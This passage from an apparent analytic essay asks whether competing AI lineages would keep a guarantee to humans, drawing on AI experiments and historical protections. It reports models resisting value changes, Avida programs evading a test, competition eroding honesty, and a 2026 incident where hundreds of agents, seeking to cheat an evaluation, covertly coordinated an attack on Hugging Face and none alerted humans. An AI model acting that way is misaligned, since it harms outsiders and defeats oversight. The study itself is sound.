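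When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their own statements, the statement that had helped most helped less, and the one that had hurt most hurt less. The agents may have been drifting back towards how the model would have worked without a statement. If so, a value that handicaps its holder is likely to weaken once the holder is allowed to edit it, and this is the kind of change that would most tempt a competing lineage.

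### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Early accounts often described the model as taking on an evil character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is more mundane and predictable than it may appear. Before training, they measured how close the model's internal representations of various test questions were to those of the harmful training data. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff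 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that the misalignment was uneven and that a model's internal activity before training partly predicted where it would occur.

This is fairly good news for preserving norms, since testers could predict which situations a planned upgrade was likely to affect. A lineage training its members to bargain harder with rivals, for example, should first check how they bargain with humans. But Li and colleagues also found no single internal direction of misalignment that carried over between differently trained models, so a detector built from one failure may miss others.

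### What a model defends when it builds a successor

Since 2024 researchers have reported that some models act to preserve their values when they believe retraining would change those values, even without being told to. Later work suggests that what a model defends depends on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five openly available models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, their whole model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each identity covered only what "I" refers to and when that thing ends, with no wishes or recommended actions.

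The models then had to approve or reject proposals that would each end one of the five while leaving the others alone. On average, models became more likely to reject the change that would end whatever they identified with, by 45 percentage points for weights, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Models trained to identify with their family were 27 points more likely to reject ending it, but 17 to 35 points less likely to reject the other changes, including replacement of their goal or preferences.

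In these models, loyalty to a lineage went with greater willingness to let its values change as long as the lineage survived, so such loyalty may not protect the lineage's promises. Shulman's superorganisms, whose members die for the group, could have the same weakness if those members identify with the group rather than with its values.

Identity also affected how models treated copies. Untrained models accepted an identical system running elsewhere as "me" in fewer than 1% of their answers. After training, models that identified with their preferences did so in 83%, and they approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 84% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models. When Hao and Ho gave the models control over a successor, those that identified with something that can exist in many copies tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. If a promise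 were part of that identity, the successor might keep it. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the models picked their answers from a list.

Companies make the successors to today's AI models, and the models' values do shift between versions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and found that their measured values clustered more tightly over time, while training to follow instructions moved those values in particular directions. But older tendencies can survive a good deal of later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers use to score answers while training other models. Reward models built on Meta's Llama leaned towards values of agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards values of communion, such as friendship. The study traced these leanings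 to the base models.

### Stubborn under one pressure, pliable under another

Much of the evidence suggests that models' values withstand argument but change when their weights are changed, though there are exceptions to both patterns. The newer models ignored 30 quarters of hostile emails, while training on 90 examples was enough to make a small model prefer owls. However, a text record of a weaker model's mistakes led several strong models astray, and the biases of the base models persisted through training on tens of thousands of human judgements.

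A better predictor may be whether the training or the record relates to the value at all. The owl examples directly targeted the preference they created, and the bad trading record contained many examples of the behaviour it encouraged. Training a scorer on ordinary preferences puts little pressure on it to unlearn a general leaning. This doesn't explain everything, since the bug-fixing notes had nothing to do with harmful requests and still halved the refusals. But the overall pattern suggests that a promise to humans would be most at risk when digital minds trained for work in which humans were in the way.

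### How far these models are from competing lineages

The models in these experiments are domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people chose which version would run next. Even in the ten-generation chain, each generation started from the same unmodified base model. A lineage that kept modifying itself might no longer have that model to start from.

The trading models managed imaginary money and couldn't spend a profit on hardware, so those that dropped their instructions didn't grow at the expense of those that kept them. No model copied itself to gain an advantage, either. Hao and Ho asked about replication only in a case where an extra copy would have no practical use. These experiments can therefore show how a value might change within a mind or between generations (the drift term in the Price equation), but they don't measure selection.

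The measured rates of drift could overestimate or underestimate future drift. Developers haven't tried very hard to make values last for centuries, and digital minds that wanted to keep a promise might do far better than today's models. But low drift scores on the trading test don't prove much, because Arike and colleagues thought their simulation was too simple to reveal drift in more capable models. The longest runs also covered fewer than 80 simulated quarters, and pressure on a real lineage would come from rivals who could study its members and use whatever worked.

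## Experiments with populations of programs and AI agents

Researchers have also built populations that do undergo selection, starting around 1990 with tiny programs that copy themselves and more recently using language models. None of these populations had promised humans anything. But some had norms that took effort to keep, such as returning help or telling the truth, and researchers recorded what happened to those norms.

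### Programs that stopped doing their own copying

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs do nothing but copy themselves. The programs take turns running and share a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. When the memory fills up, some die to make room, and those that make errors die sooner. Ray used a simulated machine so that nothing that evolved there could run on a real one. He also gave it a language that tolerates random changes, because almost any such change breaks ordinary machine code.

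Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Mutations altered its descendants, and a single changed bit started a line of parasites. The change turned a marker in the middle of the code into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the routine that does the copying. Its offspring could still reproduce by running the copying routine of a full-length neighbour, because Tierra stopped programs from writing in one another's memory but let them run any code they found there.

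Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports the arms race that followed.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | By running a neighbour's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, which the first parasite could not exploit for long |
| Later parasite | 51 | By getting round that resistance |
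| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and by making parasites copy it as well |
| Social program | 61 | Only next to similar programs, each completing a step for its neighbour |
| Cheater | 27 | By intercepting that step |

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Ray thinks this relatedness let cooperation evolve. Cooperating programs could be shorter and so copied faster, but their common ancestry did not protect cooperation from the cheaters that arrived later.

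The first parasites never took over completely. When full-length hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and then the hosts recovered. This limit on free-riding probably wouldn't help humans. A lineage that leaves the defence of human property to others is also a free rider, but it can survive without the defenders. If the defenders disappeared, humans would bear the loss and the free riders would carry on, so nothing would bring the defenders back.

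Tierra's programs couldn't foresee anything, so they are a poor model of minds that plan, but they better show how competition affects features that don't help with copying. Ray's programs shrank to as few as 22 instructions, and the smallest copied themselves in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for their ancestor. An instruction that served only others would have slowed copying.

### Playing dead for the inspector

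In a similar system called Avida, programs evolved to evade a test. Avida's co-creator Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving faster copying, so he ran every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria randomized the inputs, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test by luck. He succeeded only when he measured copying speed in the main population and deleted any program outcompeting its ancestors there.

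Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) tell this story and many like it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and conclude that such surprises are common in digital evolution. The programs didn't intend to fool anyone, but Ofria's test removed the fast copiers that showed their speed and spared the ones that happened not to. If a society of digital minds screened every new mind for loyalty to the guarantee, it would also select for any trait that helped disloyal minds pass.

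### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether language models would develop norms of generosity. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round the experimenters paired them at random and made one the donor. The other agent received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, so a donor could gain from giving only if other agents noticed and were generous to it later.

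Donors therefore saw a short record of what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before, and what the partner before that had given. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents moved on to the next generation. Six new agents joined them after reading the survivors' strategies and writing their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models that have long since been superseded.

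Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations grew clearly more cooperative on average. The Gemini 1.5 Flash populations changed little, and the GPT-4o populations became steadily less generous in all five runs. In the best run for each model, the fraction that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Even Claude populations failed to become generous in two runs out of five. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in the failed runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population has to start above some threshold to succeed, although five runs are too few to locate it. The initial strategies varied only by chance, so random differences of a few percentage points may have decided whether a population became generous or stingy.

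The experimenters also let donors punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

| Model | Encounters in which agents punished | Effect on average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell sharply |

Punishment helped the population that rarely used it but impoverished the one that used it often. Shortening the record to the recipient's last donation weakened cooperation in populations of Claude agents and ended it in populations of Gemini agents.

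Theory helps to explain why the record matters. Suppose a donation costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver, and donors help only those with a good reputation. If *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, helping can hold out against agents that never give when

*q* × *b* > *c*

In this game *b* is twice *c*, so *q*, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, must be more than one half. Digital minds might find that hard, because a lineage that could often trade through a fresh fork with no history would lower *q* for everybody.

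Knowing reputations isn't enough either, because agents that help everyone, including cheats, do just as well as agents that refuse to help cheats, so they can spread unnoticed. Once they are common, cheating becomes advantageous again. Lineages that respected human property but never punished thieves could undermine the guarantee in the same way.

Vallinder and Hughes cite work identifying eight kinds of reputation norm that can keep cooperation stable, all of which require donors to refuse recipients with a bad reputation. Humans who live on a guaranteed share and never give any support would look like free riders, so the norm would have to exempt them explicitly. The evolved strategies weren't always so strict. A tenth-generation Claude agent, picked at random, opened by giving 62% of its resources and would still give about a quarter to a partner that had given nothing. Its next partner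 would count that donation in its favour. If digital minds also counted generosity to humans when judging one another, a lineage could earn trust by supporting people who can't repay it.

The experiment doesn't show how much of Claude's success came from selection. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents tended to survive in six of the generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so some of the improvement may fall under the Price equation's term for imperfect copying rather than its term for selection. If the members of a population tend to make their rules kinder whenever they rewrite them, the population could keep a norm that selection alone would remove.

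### How a few stubborn agents change a convention

The guarantee might also last because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, as with Assadi's focal points. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such shared expectations form and break down. They paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and wasn't told it belonged to a population.

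Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations as large as 200 also reached agreement. Once a population agreed, it kept its letter as long as nobody interfered.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. With a choice of two letters, agents almost always repeated a choice that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't. But when their record was mixed, they could favour one letter over the other. One model chose M 85% of the time after a particular history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Over many meetings, asymmetries like this one pushed the whole group towards the favoured letter. Testing agents individually before they had met would not have revealed this bias.

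This is a problem for anyone who plans to certify digital minds individually, because a society of them could drift towards not counting humans as ordinary owners even if each mind is neutral on the question.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter, whatever the others did. These committed agents had only a limited effect until they passed a certain number, when the entire population switched to their letter. In theoretical models this tipping point is between 10% and 40% of a population, and in a laboratory experiment with people it was about 25%. Among the AI agents the tipping point depended heavily on the convention, as it took a larger minority to displace a favoured letter than an unfavoured one.

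Critics objected that the models might have recognized a well-known experiment from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answered that the objection overlooks the group's tipping points and its bias towards particular letters, neither of which is obvious from the rules. The answer is reasonable, though prior knowledge could still have helped the models agree faster.

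Copying makes committed minorities easy to produce. If the tipping point is 25%, an attacker in a society of a million minds needs to add about 333,000 committed copies to make up a quarter of the enlarged population. With enough hardware, that could take an afternoon. Defenders of the guarantee could do the same. However, upholding the guarantee uses resources, unlike choosing one letter instead of another, so a minority pushing to drop it would probably need fewer members than one pushing to adopt it.

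### Winning an audience at the expense of the truth

Honesty is often a disadvantage in competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured how competing for an audience's approval affected honesty in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated audience members, played by GPT-4o mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

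The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
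| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models, although they were instructed to stay truthful and keep to the source. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material not listed in the product description.

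El and Zou's headline result, a 188.6% increase in one model's disinformation on social media, amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. The other model's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra contests, so it is doubtful that the false claims appealed to customers. The models may have learned a more confident and specific style that produced more errors as a side effect.

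The gains in appeal seem real. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches by Llama, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

The customers in this experiment had a direct interest in the truth, but competition for their approval still made most measures worse because they couldn't check the claims. Humans under the guarantee would be in a weaker position, because digital minds would compete for the approval of other digital minds, who would lose nothing if a winning pitch relied on cheating humans.

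### Seven hundred agents and an outsider

In July 2026, a group of AI agents had an unplanned chance to harm a third party. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used this channel, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their instructions. Most hoped to learn how the test calculated its scores.

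METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Of 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, that its own task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and carried on.

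The agents treated one another much better. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no obvious free-riding. Many of the agents that ended their own runs for the group, mentioned earlier, believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they were less generous than they looked. At least one had plenty of time left but ended its run after others urged it to.

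This was the kind of cooperation Vallinder and Hughes hoped to see, and it made the attack possible. Claude's agents needed several generations to build trust in the donor game, whereas these agents, mostly copies of one model, trusted strangers within minutes, often because of a cryptic one-line message.

### What the incident says about copies

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model and about 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies behaved alike on the most important question, whether to join, but they took on different roles. A few coordinated hundreds of others, some specialized, and those with little time left volunteered for risky experiments. These differences mostly followed from an agent's circumstances, such as how much time it had.

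There were exceptions. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept its access but avoided an action that could have deleted Hugging Face's running systems. A third considered messaging a researcher to request private data, but asked the group first. Another agent objected that this would be manipulation, and the third agent never sent the message. A single objection protected an outsider because the agent had asked for consent and accepted the answer.

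No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. This is a problem for Shulman's proposal that lineages police each other through joint teams in which any one member can raise the alarm. If each member had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, a group of 700 would almost certainly produce a report. But the chances aren't independent when the members are copies that share a blind spot and can read one another's justifications. A clear reporting channel might have helped, which would be easy to test.

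The investigation can't show whether the agents agreed because they shared a disposition that would have led each of them to attack alone or because they followed the crowd. Participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a breakthrough that made the attack practical, which fits both explanations. METR also counted only agents that took part in the channel, so the percentages leave out any that found it and left without taking part. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records and warn that those systems make mistakes.

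### Whom the norms protected

Reputation did the most to sustain norms, provided that agents could see far enough back into past behavior and had something to gain from one another. It failed in the audience experiment because the judges couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

Being able to punish was useful, but punishing habitually was destructive. This agrees with the code-reading games, in which programs that could answer defection with defection rarely had to. But the agents that punished too much were also trying to uphold cooperation. A society that policed the guarantee too zealously could make it so burdensome that it was abandoned.

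Shared origin had the most troubling effects. It made cooperation easier in Tierra and almost effortless among OpenAI's agents, but the benefits went to relatives and not to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Hendrycks predicted this pattern, though OpenAI's agents had been trained on hard hacking tasks and given impossible ones, so they are hardly a typical sample of digital minds. Copies of a mind that cared deeply about outsiders might agree just as readily to protect those outsiders.

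### What these small worlds leave out

In the donor game, a norm that used up 0.01% of its holders' resources would affect who survived only when the sixth and seventh richest agents were almost tied. Selection tends to outweigh luck only when the population size multiplied by the disadvantage is well above one. With 12 agents, luck would hide any disadvantage much smaller than about 8%. To detect a disadvantage of 0.01%, researchers would need well over 10,000 agents. The experiments can therefore show what happens to norms that use up a large share of their holders' resources, but the guarantee may use up only a small share.

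Ten generations are also few compared with the thousands over which a norm might fade if following it were only a slight disadvantage. El and Zou trained their models only once. The donor game kept its population at 12 however rich the agents became, so greater wealth never led to more copies. Most of the populations contained only one model, whereas a real society would mix lineages with different histories. Tierra's programs evolved for very long periods and competed for space, but they had no values to lose.

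A closer test would add members to the donor game who receive gifts but can never give any, and let the other agents stop giving to them. Researchers could then see whether support for these members lasted longer when giving to them counted towards an agent's reputation. Vallinder and Hughes spent about $10 on ten generations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, so a thousand generations would have cost about $1,000.

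## The historical record of protections for weaker groups

Governments have kept and broken promises for centuries, far longer than any experiment with AI agents has run. The promises in written constitutions are the easiest to study because researchers have counted nearly all of these documents. Constitutions protect many people besides the weak, but a guarantee to humans would probably appear in a similar document.

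### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. It counted a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards.

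*The Endurance of National Constitutions* puts the median lifespan of a national constitution at nineteen years. As the book's introduction recounts, Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years so that the dead would not govern the living. Digital minds that replaced one another every few months might likewise object to being bound by a promise their predecessors made to humans.

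Wars, coups and new constitutions in neighbouring countries all made a constitution more likely to end, but its design mattered too. It lasted longer if courts could review whether laws complied with it and if legislators could easily amend it. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution with fairly easy amendment rules had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one with fairly difficult rules. Approval by the public helped in democracies but not in dictatorships. The American constitution is an exception, because it has lasted despite being short and hard to amend (*What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book).

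A 70% chance of lasting 50 years is equivalent to an annual risk of ending of about 0.7%. If that risk never changed, the constitution would have about an even chance of lasting a century and one chance in 1,250 of lasting a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a millennium, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%. The risk may fall after the first 50 years, but too few constitutions have lasted that long to tell.

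A constitution can also outlast the protections in it. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia persuaded legislators to lift the limits on their terms in office, and the constitutions otherwise stayed in force. In Peru and Venezuela, where the legislature opposed the change, presidents replaced the whole constitution. Mexico has kept its one-term limit since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to people's great respect for the document. For digital minds, easy amendment might therefore help preserve the constitution while making it simpler to remove the clause protecting humans.

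Elkins and colleagues think constitutions work mainly by helping people act together. A citizen who confronts a lawbreaking president alone will probably fail, but a written rule lets everyone see what counts as a violation and so when to resist. This works best when the people who can resist are also those whose rights are at stake. Under the guarantee, digital minds would have to resist violations of humans' rights.

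### The Edict of Nantes

In 1598 Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which ended more than three decades of civil war between Catholics and Protestants. The Protestants, called Huguenots, were a small minority but had armies. The edict let them worship in specified places, hold public office and take their lawsuits to courts with some Protestant judges. Henry also let them keep garrisons in more than a hundred fortified places. He declared the edict perpetual and irrevocable.

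The Huguenots kept their right to worship for 56 years after they lost the military power to defend it. Louis XIII defeated them in a series of revolts in the 1620s, and their strongest port, La Rochelle, surrendered in 1628 after a siege of more than a year. In the peace of 1629, he took away their fortresses but confirmed their right to worship. They even stayed loyal to the crown during the rebellions of 1648 to 1653.

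Louis XIV began to restrict the Edict of Nantes in the 1660s without repealing it. His officials read it as narrowly as they could and banned whatever it didn't expressly allow. They demolished churches, closed professions to Huguenots and abolished the mixed courts. From 1681 they lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes to terrorize the families into converting. In October 1685 Louis revoked the edict on the grounds that most Huguenots had become Catholics, so it no longer served a purpose. Perhaps 200,000 people fled abroad, though he had forbidden them to leave.

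A Huguenot born in 1629, the year the Huguenots lost their right to keep fortified towns, could have reached middle age believing that the king's word was enough protection. Humans who had given up their means of defence should therefore not take a few decades of good treatment as strong evidence that it would continue. In the last years of the Edict of Nantes, officials stopped honouring it even though it was still law. Louis XIV then justified revoking it by claiming that most Huguenots had converted to Catholicism. A court could similarly stop counting people with brain implants as human and declare that a guarantee protecting humans had nobody left to protect.

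Louis drove out the Huguenots even though many were skilled craftsmen and merchants and losing them was bad for the French economy. The persecution did not cause a general panic among property owners, perhaps because Catholics were confident that he would not treat them the same way. Assadi expects AIs to respect human property for fear that their own would be taken next, but that fear is weak when it is clear which group is being targeted.

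### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain offers a more hopeful case. After banning its citizens from trading in slaves in 1807, it spent sixty years trying to stop the rest of the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that this cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year, including lost business as well as naval patrols. That share is 180 times the 0.01% of income that humans receive in the century-long example.

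The captives on the slave ships had nothing to offer Britain and no way to punish it for ignoring them. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence in its campaign against the slave trade largely to domestic politics. The most committed abolitionists were religious reformers who thought their own society was corrupt, and they had enough votes in Parliament to matter when the main factions were evenly matched. A similar minority among digital minds might keep protections for humans in force even if most others hardly cared about them.

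Around 1850, at the peak of Britain's campaign against the slave trade, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Over the whole campaign, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But they reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, the largest remaining market, banned it in 1850. By then, nearly 80% of slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

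Britain's ban on the slave trade was difficult to enforce because Britain had competitors. Planters in Cuba and Brazil could keep buying captives after British planters had to stop, and they gained customers as a result. A lineage of digital minds with a burdensome norm would have the same disadvantage against lineages without one. Britain could bear this disadvantage because it had the strongest navy and a fast-growing industrial economy, and it used that strength to make its rivals follow the same rule.

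The campaign stopped when the slave trade did, so Britain might have continued for longer than sixty years. But such a campaign was very unusual. Kaufmann and Pape note that states almost never accept large losses for a moral goal abroad, citing the United States' withdrawal from Somalia after it lost eighteen soldiers. Protection was also incomplete, since officials placed many freed captives in long apprenticeships or indentured labour. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues from the same campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and reconsider the alternatives.

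### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Tasmania is probably the most frightening precedent. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many skills. When British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century, the Tasmanians had poor canoes and may not have been able to fish or light new fires, though historians dispute some of this. They lived in family bands and had no central government that could make a treaty. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fights until few Tasmanians were left, and the colonial authorities moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. People with Tasmanian ancestry still live in the region, but their society did not survive the conquest.

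Assadi told Filan that this conquest comes closest of all to what people fear from AI. But the two sides shared no legal system, and he added that the gap in capability was enormous from the start. Filan answered that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become that large too. Assadi agreed, but he expects humans and AIs to have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

His reply therefore depends on whether shared institutions still protect people once the gap is large. The Cherokees had more of this protection than the Tasmanians did. They adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. White settlers moved onto their land in Georgia anyway, and President Andrew Jackson broke the agreements instead of enforcing them. Assadi argues that this was irrational even on selfish grounds, because it gave tribes further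 west good reason to fight to the death instead of making deals. But the damage to America's reputation didn't stop Jackson. Filan observes that the United States could hardly have policed its own president.

Assadi cites cases in which conquerors left the conquered with more. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, because this made Mexico easier to govern. In a story he recounts, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In British India, the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles until 1948, the year after the British left. Assadi concludes that total expropriation and genocide are rare even in very unequal conquests.

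In all these examples, the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Mexican nobles and Indian princes helped to govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. Digital minds could govern themselves, and humans living on a guaranteed share would have no labour to tax. A separate danger is that the power protecting a weaker group may disappear, as happened before Hyderabad's rulers lost their position.

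### A change nobody chose

A norm can end without anyone breaking it. Assadi's paper used the spread of farming as its model of a change driven by competition. In the Hear This Idea interview, he explained that this story is only a plausible outline of a change that took thousands of years, because early farmers left no accounts of whether they regretted the switch. Some evidence from ancient DNA supports the view that farmers displaced foragers by outnumbering them. Even if farming was better for people, it would still be a change that nobody chose.

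Farming also weakened protections within groups. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so hunter-gatherers share their kills, which protects anyone who comes home with nothing. They have sometimes enforced this by killing skilled hunters who refused to share. Farmers could store grain and defend it, and farming societies generally became much more hierarchical. Sharing could decline without anyone arguing that it was wrong, because it had become less necessary for survival and groups that organized themselves differently grew faster.

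This may be the closest historical parallel to selection against a norm protecting humans. But the sharing norm had an advantage that a guarantee for humans lacks, because any hunter might one day need a share of someone else's kill.

### What ended protections, and what still could

*AGI and Lock-In*, the Forethought report on lasting institutions, lists four main reasons why past governments were unstable. The report considers a single dominant institution. The table applies the same reasons to a society of competing lineages, where the guarantee would be harder to maintain.

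| Past cause | Example | Among competing digital lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest or pressure from outside | Japan had almost given up guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853 | Continues as long as there is more than one independent power |
| Ageing and death | New leaders brought new policies in the Soviet Union and communist China | Mostly disappears, but an owner can replace a mind at any time |
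| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Probably speeds up, then stops once there is little left to invent |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Becomes rarer if loyal copies serve as soldiers, but a corrupted copy could be repeated throughout an army |

The second cause may matter less than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because other dangers remove most dictators first.

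Forethought's list concerns the stability of governments, but a stable government can still end a protection it granted. No foreign army or rebellion forced Louis XIV to revoke the Edict of Nantes. His state was far more secure than that of Henry IV, who had granted the edict partly because he feared more war. A digital government that no longer faced invasion, succession or revolt would have fewer selfish reasons to keep a promise to humans. Its stability would help them only if it valued the promise for its own sake.

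Revolts have also created protections. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, won their freedom, and founded Haiti in 1804. If loyal machines had made revolt impossible, slavery there could have continued indefinitely. Whether humans would gain from a stable order therefore depends partly on what rights they had when it became stable.

### What the record leaves out

The surviving records are a selective sample. Elkins and colleagues tried to count every constitution, so their averages don't depend on which ones became famous. However, they left out a handful that ended in the calendar year they began, and they counted only independent states. Many of history's most vulnerable groups never had a written constitution. The Tasmanians left no written account of their defeat, so historians rely largely on what settlers recorded. The Huguenots were literate and had friends abroad,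 which is one reason people still know about their persecution. Small groups that received a promise and disappeared soon afterwards may have left no record of themselves or the promise. The opposite bias may also exist, since historians tend to write more about broken promises than about arrangements that nobody disturbed.

In these historical cases, all the parties were human. Abolitionists could ask people to imagine themselves in chains, and an emulation might respond to such an appeal much as people did. Nobody knows whether an AI with no biological past would. Human prejudice also did a great deal of harm. Assadi describes Jackson as hostile to Native Americans. Digital minds might have no comparable hatred of humans. They also wouldn't need human land for farming, though they might want its energy and materials.

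Finally, most protected groups had something to bargain with. The Huguenots had armies at first and valuable skills until the end, and conquered peoples paid taxes. Protections that worked under those conditions may fail for people who can neither resist nor contribute. The captives on the slave ships and the Tasmanians were closer to the position humans might end up in. Britain sent warships to rescue the captives in the same decades that its settlers were destroying Tasmanian society. The captives had a well-organized movement in Parliament on their side, while the Tasmanians had only scattered sympathizers. Two cases are too few to show how often such a movement would exist among digital minds, or how many lineages it could persuade. It is also unclear whether the years in these records would correspond to calendar years or to years of thought for faster minds.

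## Estimates of political change when minds run faster than humans

Historians measure the time between upheavals in calendar years, which has worked because people have always thought at about the same speed. Digital minds could fit centuries of thought into a few months. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happen as often as they have historically, but on digital minds' timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. They conclude that humans would need extremely stable peace and economic protections.

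If digital minds think 1,000 times faster than humans, they go through 80,000 years of thought during an 80-year human life. Half of national constitutions have ended within nineteen years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 3.6% if the risk is constant. If that risk applied to each year of digital thought, a person could expect to see about 2,900 constitutions end in a lifetime, compared with about three at human speed. The 87 years that the Edict of Nantes stood would pass in about a month.

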